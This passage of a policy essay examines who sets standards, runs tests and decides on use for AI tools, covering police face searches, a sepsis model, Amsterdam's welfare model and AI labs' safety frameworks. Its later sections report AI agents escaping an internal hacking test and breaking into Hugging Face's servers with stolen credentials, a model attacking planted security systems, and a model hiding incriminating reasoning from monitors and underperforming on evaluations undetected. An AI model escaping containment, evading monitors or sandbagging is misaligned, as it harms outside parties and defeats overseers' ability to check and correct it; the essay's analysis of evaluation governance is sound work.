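With the harness, the vendor would no longer run the test, but the buyer still might. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes it as testing models against criteria that the government specifies. If the command that wants a tool writes those criteria, it can set an easy pass mark or leave out the hard cases, and the results will look more objective than before. The test would be more independent if another office wrote the criteria, kept some questions secret from both the vendor and the command, and recorded every run so that nobody could report only the best one.

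### NSPM-11 and what has followed

President Trump signed a broader order on 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security and told the military and the intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The order contains a good deal about testing all the same:

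| Task | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September 2026 |
| Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems | 3 September 2026 |
| Plan for more computing power, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and OMB, with other agencies | 3 September 2026 |
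| Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

Of the order's provisions, the standard test methods come closest to a structural separation. Two White House officials, the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, must review the methods before publication, so individual programmes could no longer invent their own. But the White House is also pressing for rapid adoption, the methods will come from organisations that use AI heavily themselves, and a common method doesn't determine who carries out the test.

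The governance policy could have more effect on who signs. Trump asked for it to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, and named M-25-21 as the example. If OMB copies those rules closely, users of national security systems will get a written impact assessment with a reviewer's comments attached, which many of them may not have now. But the reviewer may work for the unit that wants the tool, and the policy would encourage letting the mission owner accept the risk. Much of the record would probably be classified, so a mismatch like the one a reporter spotted at NASA would be harder for an outsider to find.

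Civil liberties groups doubt the order's safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the order only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The order makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties, but it also tells the same officials to adopt AI quickly.

Directive 3000.09 matters most for weapons, because it makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing how autonomous weapons are developed, tested and used. Review at that level takes the decision away from the programme that wants the weapon. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how often a review has changed or stopped one. CSIS's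 *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order gives the directive its first fixed revision schedule, with a review every year. Annual reviews could keep the testing rules up to date with the technology, but they could also give officials who find the rules inconvenient a regular chance to loosen them.

The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a limited revision. That month a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. If Congress puts testing requirements into law, the Barrier Removal Board will have no power to waive them.

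## Police, hospitals and cities: the owner's test against an outsider's

American agencies' records seldom show what a reviewer found or how the agency responded. Records from British police, American hospitals and the city of Amsterdam are fuller. In all three cases, someone tested an AI tool and got an unwelcome result, and people with a stake in the tool then had to decide what to do.

### British police and the match threshold

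UK police forces look for suspects by searching the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture, such as a still from a security camera, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photos, scores each for similarity and returns those above a match threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more of the right ones. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, police run about 25,000 searches a month. They treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at it before anyone acts.

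The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, provides the system. It commissioned the test with the police's chief scientific adviser and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, ran the test. At the threshold police were using, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database.

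The laboratory also measured how often the software returned someone when it should have returned nobody. Tom Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that this happened in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people.

The Home Office had already found problems when it tested an upgrade of the software in 2022. The upgrade produced seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports these results, drawing on internal police documents. The outsider's test found the same kind of fault two years after the owner's.

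A minister told Parliament that the Home Office received NPL's draft findings in March 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the month after making it.

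A match threshold determines which faces the software returns, not whether police may use the software at all, but here it had a similar effect to a pass mark. NPL had shown how the error rates depended on the threshold, so whoever set it also chose how much bias to accept. Parallel Parliament's *Police* records the government's explanation that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. An outsider ran the test, but the police kept control of the standard, much as the head of the claims office could respond to a bad score by lowering her pass mark from 84 to 80.

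### What the higher threshold would have cost

The forces had a serious argument against the higher threshold, since a detective who gets no match may never identify a rapist. Wilding and Boffey quote police documents describing "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". But the figures of 56% and 14% don't show how many real suspects the higher threshold hid, because they count all potential matches, whether or not they were correct.

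NPL's error rates support the police's case on this point. If they held in everyday use, no more than about 5.5% of searches for any of the three ethnic groups would return a wrong match, so most of the 42 percentage points lost would have been correct matches. But pictures from real crimes are often blurred or badly lit, and Scottish evidence suggests the opposite. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that about 98% of Police Scotland's searches produced no match or lead. If forces elsewhere had similar results, most of the lost matches would have produced no leads.

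Police could have settled this by following up a random sample of searches at both thresholds and counting the correct matches. That would have taken longer than a month, but in the meantime they could have kept the higher threshold or used the lower one only for the most serious crimes.

The Home Office and the NPCC also controlled who heard about the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with both bodies. The draft findings had reached the Home Office about 20 months earlier. The Home Office published the full report on 4 December 2025, and the dispute over the threshold became public within days. Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell Wilding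 and Boffey which threshold police were now using.

### Whether officers caught the false matches

Police justified the lower threshold partly by pointing out that trained people check every match. The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether such safeguards were consistent and robust, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025).

The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to the summary in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a potential match without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and kept custody photos they should have deleted. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticisms come from the inspectors.

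These findings weaken the case for the lower threshold, although "in some cases" could mean a handful or thousands. They also make it less reassuring that, according to the NPCC's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches as of November 2025. If officers don't record why someone became a suspect, a later reviewer may be unable to trace a wrongful arrest to the software.

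The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is more than the 56% recorded before the NPCC raised the threshold, and far more than the 14% recorded afterwards. The two sources may count matches differently, but police were almost certainly not using the higher threshold for most of that year.

Replacement software from another supplier, Idemia, should reduce the conflict between accuracy and fairness. NPL tested it before the Home Office put it into service, and the Home Office said in December 2025 that police could use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the software as "without bias". The earlier wording is more accurate because changing the settings could bring the bias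 back. The Home Office had expected the software to become operational in 2026, but forces will now be able to adopt it from 2027.

The same announcement promised a law requiring independent tests for bias and a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. The watchdog could take over part of the decision on use, but the plans do not settle the pass mark for the tests. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans and asked who would determine "the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications". If chief constables still decide, a compulsory test could end the same way as the 2024 test.

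Not every force has put leads first. Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for wanted people, after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems. It did so before the regulator's auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing the cameras means giving up arrests, as raising the threshold does, so a force's stake in the result does not always decide the outcome.

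### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have a different problem, because even an honest test by the developer may show little about how a tool will work on their wards. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff.

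Epic told customers that its sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

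At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The two tests also defined sepsis differently, which could account for part of the gap. But a hospital that bought the model because of the company's figures could not have known how large the gap was without testing the model on its own patients.

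A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), showed how a model can look accurate without being useful. The model had an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from a patient's whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, the model did about as well as guessing. Part of its apparent skill therefore came from picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

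Epic revised the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. It also reported that Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Wong's team had no power over what Epic sold or what hospitals bought, but it had influence because it had the records it needed and was free to publish. Press coverage and customer complaints may also have pushed Epic to act.

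### Why a hospital's own test can be better

The Michigan researchers were independent of Epic, but they were testing a product that their own university's hospital could use. Under the definitions used for the claims office, their study was closer to a buyer's first-party evaluation than to a third-party one. Its local data were a strength, because a model's performance depends on the patients, how staff record their symptoms and how quickly doctors already spot the disease.

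The number of false alarms, for example, depends on how common sepsis is. In Michigan the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83% of the other patients. If it had the same rates in a hospital where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, compared with nearly 7% in Michigan, it would raise about seven correct alerts (0.33 × 20) and 167 false ones (0.17 × 980) for every 1,000 patients. Staff would have to check about 26 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, instead of eight. An outside laboratory could therefore measure the model's accuracy perfectly in Michigan and still mislead the second hospital about its workload.

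Accuracy also varies between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested Epic's model at nine hospitals in one American network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. An average for the network would have hidden that the model was nearly useless at some hospitals.

A hospital can also test whether a tool helps patients, which an outsider with only a file of old records cannot do. Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Epic's model in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Staff saw the alerts for only some of the 598 patients. When they saw them, the typical patient got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the benefit may be due as much to how MetroHealth organised its response as to the model. The hospital had a stake in a good result, but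 random assignment left it much less room to bias the comparison than choosing easy files would have.

Like any buyer, a hospital bears the consequences of a bad tool, such as false alarms that its own nurses have to answer. But an executive who has announced an AI programme may not want to hear that it failed, and a hospital rarely has to publish its results.

Many US hospitals do not test the predictive models they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got their models from the company that supplied their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

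Later figures from the US health department's technology office, also published in 2025, are higher. In 2024, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Changes in the questions could explain some of the increase. Like the federal agencies' inventory, both surveys rely on organisations describing their own work, and a hospital that checked one model on a few dozen patients might answer yes.

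Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test tools locally if they had healthy finances, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. A small rural hospital is therefore more likely to depend on the vendor's figures, and its patients may differ most from those in the vendor's data. An outside test on similar patients elsewhere would clearly improve on those figures. A regional body could also supply statisticians to test the tool on the hospital's own records, which would combine local data with evaluators who have no stake in the purchase.

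### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its own tool, Smart Check, and abandoned it after disappointing results. Smart Check was a model for selecting which welfare applications investigators should examine for errors or fraud, a choice that caseworkers made by judgement. The city hoped the model would send fewer people for investigation, find more real problems and treat groups of applicants equally. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

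The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and left out obvious sources of bias such as nationality. In early tests, it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers adjusted the weights of the training examples until most of the difference disappeared. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023.

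In the pilot, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding problems. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly half a million euros.

Outside advice alone did not stop Smart Check. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the model before the pilot, but the city went ahead. A review by the consultancy Deloitte did not end the project either. The city's commitments about the test seem to have mattered more. It had promised to try the model on live cases before adopting it, compare the results with its caseworkers' and check for bias group by group. Each commitment made a failure easier to recognise. If the city had tested only overall accuracy on old files, as the claims office did,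 Smart Check might have passed.

The outside critics may still have had an indirect effect. The Dutch government had fallen in 2021 after the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud. Amsterdam's politicians knew that a biased fraud model could end their careers, and the Participation Council and members of the city council had put the risks on record. The alderman responsible for welfare therefore had reason to avoid a bad tool as well as to adopt a good one. Ending the project was also fairly easy, since caseworkers were still doing the job. British detectives had no equally quick way to search 19 million photos without their tool.

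### Who held each role

| Role | UK face searches | Sepsis model in Michigan | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | A chief constable, for all forces | The hospital, within Epic's advice | The city |
| Choosing the evaluator | Home Office, with the police | The researchers themselves | The city |
| Running the test | National Physical Laboratory | University researchers | The city |
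| Controlling access | Home Office | The hospital, for patient records | The city |
| Controlling publication | Home Office | The researchers | The city |
| Deciding on use | Police chiefs | The hospital | The city's alderman |

Separating the evaluator from the owner is not enough. The British case had the worst outcome even though the National Physical Laboratory did its job, because police could change the threshold afterwards and explain their reasons in private. The Dutch case had the best outcome even though Amsterdam held every role. The city had said in advance what the model was supposed to achieve, which made it harder to redefine success when the results came in.

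Three cases can't establish a rule, and these three are not a fair sample. Journalists look for scandals, and an organisation that drops a tool after a bad result seldom announces it. The pause in Essex, for example, takes up a single sentence in the regulator's article. Suppose that owners override an unwelcome result in 10 cases out of 100 and accept it in the other 90. If the public hears about 80% of the overrides but only 5% of the acceptances, it will know of eight overrides and four or five acceptances, so nearly two thirds of the known cases will be overrides.

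The bias can also run the other way. Amsterdam let reporters study Smart Check closely, which a city with something to hide would probably have refused. The overrides that come to light may also be the ones that were documented, as the police threshold was, because a manager who lowers a pass mark in conversation leaves no record.

A complete list of tests would give a better estimate than any collection of scandals. Britain's planned law could produce such a list if it required police to publish every independent bias test, the thresholds in force before and after each test, and the reasons for any change.

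## How AI labs test their own models

Leading AI labs hold most of the roles in testing their own models, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, but they have more to lose from a bad result. Amsterdam's caseworkers could carry on without the tool, while a lab that holds back a model loses sales and may fall behind a rival. Many labs have published safety frameworks that explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research institute GovAI, count 11 other companies that have followed.

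### From the threshold to the release

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes and also needs safeguards during development.

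Internal teams then test the model. Some run automated sets of questions, while red teams try to jailbreak it, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate checks for research, for use within the company and for public release, since a model can do harm before any customer sees it. Staff write up the results, often in a system card, a public document that accompanies a new model. Executives then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

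A lab gains from a high score on most benchmarks, but it may gain from a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, because crossing a threshold means paying for stronger safeguards or delaying the model. Testers under pressure could keep the score low without falsifying results, for example by giving up after a few poor prompts.

Few of these thresholds are numerical. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but in October 2024 it began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a practical reason, but deciding whether a model could "significantly help" an amateur requires judgement, and the forensic experts showed more bias on the measure that relied on judgement.

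### Who can change a threshold or stop a release

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks after the framework | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees it |
| Who assesses the evidence | Internal experts draft a risk report | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations |
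| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gives an outside evaluator a veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, even the company's own advisory group can only make recommendations, which leaders may reject. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils approved the company's response when a model neared a threshold. These frameworks are also largely voluntary. OpenAI, for example, deals with its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

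One Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, approves releases and receives complaints that the company has broken it. The officer and the chief executive normally approve a risk report before sending it to the board and the Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little risk because rivals' models are already dangerous. The extra check makes sense because a company can easily convince itself of that argument. But the officer interprets the policy, and so would presumably decide whether Anthropic had relied on the argument heavily enough to need the board's and the Trust's approval.

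Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must see the full risk report, and they can complain anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised the full report to all staff with regular security clearance. It narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

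OpenAI has changed its testers' place in the company several times. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the people leading this research all reported to the head of safety. The head of safety reports to a vice-president in charge of both research and safety, which OpenAI had merged earlier in 2026. The merger was supposed to give safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions. It also means testers and developers share a boss, so the testers lack what IEEE calls managerial independence.

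OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to TNW. The closures show how easily the company's leaders can reorganise the staff whose job is to warn them. None of the three teams was mainly responsible for release tests, so the closures aren't evidence that testing got worse.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

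Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic (2026) removed this commitment from the rewritten policy it published on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has moved some of its former commitments into the second group.

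Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause would not make the world safer if less careful companies carried on, because the careful company would fall behind and those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it does not. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

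The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that, since 2024, an escape clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. The clause had originally applied only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still worry that dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation.

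They also report another argument for the change. If crossing a threshold can trigger a pause, the company has a strong reason not to admit that a model has crossed it. Without that penalty, its testers may report danger more candidly. This is plausible, but candid reports are worth less if nobody has to act on them. In Gujarat, accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly at plants where the regulator was likely to act on them. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it could conclude in one of them that the risk was high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund were still fairly positive about the new policy overall, partly because they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep.

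Anthropic also keeps adjusting its thresholds. In February 2026, it redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research, then revised it in April and July. A model now crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible main cause. In July, Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not be. But crossing this threshold is one of the two conditions that oblige Anthropic to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so it has an interest in a narrow definition.

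An earlier change had more awkward timing. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to prevent theft by any sophisticated insider. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The company explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by a few employees. That may be correct, but an organisation that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it will appear to be doing so in order to pass. Anthropic at least publishes each change with its reasons, which Britain's police chiefs did not do when they lowered their match threshold.

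### Internal findings that changed a release

The best-documented recent case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and automatically monitored every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. When Astra came out on 3 September, only a small group of testers was due to get access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

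Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so they wrote a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

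An outside team could have written the same test, but it would have needed access to an unreleased model with its safeguards relaxed. Internal staff already had that access, and they could tell the engineers what to fix. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak attempts aimed at getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who failed could try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 36% (1 − 0.915⁵). OpenAI has other defences besides refusals, so the real chance may be lower.

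The Astra case does not show how long the finding delayed the release, because OpenAI is the only source for the delay and did not say when it would otherwise have released the model. The company may also gain from announcing that its new model is alarmingly capable. But it accepted costs, including limits on a feature that customers would pay for and extra monitoring that uses a lot of computing power, so the announcement is hard to dismiss as publicity.

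Another pause that summer came after a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test in July and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting a large one on 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the delayed runs included its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Because the break-in forced OpenAI to act, this pause is weaker evidence that internal testers can stop a project. The break-in also shows that a first-party test can harm outsiders who had no say in how the company ran it.

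OpenAI's testers learned from the incident in a way that would have been difficult for outsiders. They took the hardest tasks from the test the agents had been running and added tempting security systems, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its job. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. The testers also reran more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol.

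The same overview reports the unwelcome result that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working out an answer. Monitors read these notes to detect misbehaviour, and Astra was less likely than Sol to include anything incriminating. Astra could do badly on an evaluation without getting caught when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks.

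OpenAI published this finding and released the model the same day. The decision may have been right, since Astra misbehaved less than Sol when not told to misbehave. The hacking result, by contrast, had delayed the work, because OpenAI had decided in advance that a model with Critical hacking ability needed stronger safeguards. It reported no similar threshold for a model that had become harder to monitor, and promised to keep investigating. As with Smart Check, a standard set in advance made a bad result harder to disregard. OpenAI's rule may not last, because eWeek reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its framework.

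Internal red teams have limits too. One of Anthropic's goals for the period when AI can automate research is an internal red team that finds more potential jailbreaks than everyone in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report. Presumably it cannot yet rely on its own team to do that.

### Why a lab's score can differ from an outsider's

Developers and outsiders tend to report on different things. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found that developers' reports on matters such as bias and environmental impact were sparse and often superficial, while academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. Only developers could say with authority where their training data came from or what training had cost, and they often left this out. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely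 on public information and products, which rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

When a lab and an outside group run the same benchmark, a gap between their scores may have nothing to do with bias. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested it and got about 10%. If OpenAI used the 180 problems available in December and Epoch used its later set of 290, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so chance can't explain a 15-point gap.

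Several other differences could explain why OpenAI's headline score for o3 was higher than Epoch's. OpenAI had given o3 more computing power, and the version it released was not the one it had tested in December. Epoch suggested that the different sets of problems might also have mattered. Extra attempts alone can have a large effect. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each problem, and the tester counted any success in three independent attempts, it would score 27% (1 − 0.9³). There is no evidence that OpenAI scored o3 this way, but a percentage is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. OpenAI had also published a lower score for a less generous setting in December, and it was close to Epoch's. The headline score was therefore probably genuine, but it was for a system that customers could not buy.

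The version of Meta's Llama 4 that came second on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* revealed that Meta had also tested 27 versions privately, which allowed it to select the one that scored best. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would on average have been about two standard errors too high.

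The Astra results could produce a similar mismatch in 2026. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking skills with the special access it gives to security professionals, and the 56% for Sol also came from a model without its usual safeguards. An outsider who repeated either test with an ordinary account would probably get a lower figure, even if neither side was biased. The version without safeguards is often the right one for testing danger, because it shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. A customer who wants to know how the product behaves needs results from the ordinary version.

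To separate bias from these differences, an outsider could first repeat the lab's test with the same version, prompts, number of attempts and computing power, but with new questions of the same difficulty. If the score drops, the lab may have picked its best result or trained on the old questions. If the score stays about the same, the outsider can change one setting at a time until the test setup matches what customers get, and see how much of the gap each change accounts for. This works only if the lab discloses its settings and keeps the old version available, which many outsiders can't count on.

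Even then, the comparison covers only the tests the lab chose to publish. Finding an unpublished test would require the lab's internal records or an employee willing to mention it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no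 details.

The three researchers OpenAI fired deny mishandling information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

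Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right, and both sides have reputations to protect. The accounts may both be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. It would help to know what the researchers shared, whether a written rule forbade it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety. If it had only warned those staff, the researchers' explanation would be much more likely.

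The case does show how little protection an internal evaluator has in a dispute. OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the alleged breach, decided who was at fault and chose the penalty. The researchers addressed their letter to bodies including the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees releases, and the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on them. They wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in saying so, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had been right to fire them, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Some of Boeing's delegated employees had a similar fear, despite their formal duty to the regulator.

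A small loss of candour could cancel out the insiders' advantage. In the earlier example, an insider who found 90% of a model's faults and reported half of them disclosed 45% of the faults, while an outsider who found 40% and reported them all disclosed 40%. If the insider became more cautious and reported only 40% of what she found, she would disclose 36%, less than the outsider.

Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises would not clearly cover an employee who told an invited evaluator too much, because that is a question of confidentiality. Anthropic would also be judging its own conduct if it faced a complaint. OpenAI has since begun to address the confidentiality problem. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published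 on 16 November, announced that METR and three other organisations would start working inside the company under a protocol that covers their discussions with employees. If the protocol is clear enough, staff will at least know in advance what they may tell an evaluator.

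## Outside evaluators who depend on the labs for access

Anyone can test a released chatbot with an ordinary account, but an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or read internal records. Kalkar and colleagues write that the developer sets the terms whether it volunteers for an outside evaluation or commissions and pays for one. Some developers have reportedly given evaluators little information about the model and very little time to test it.

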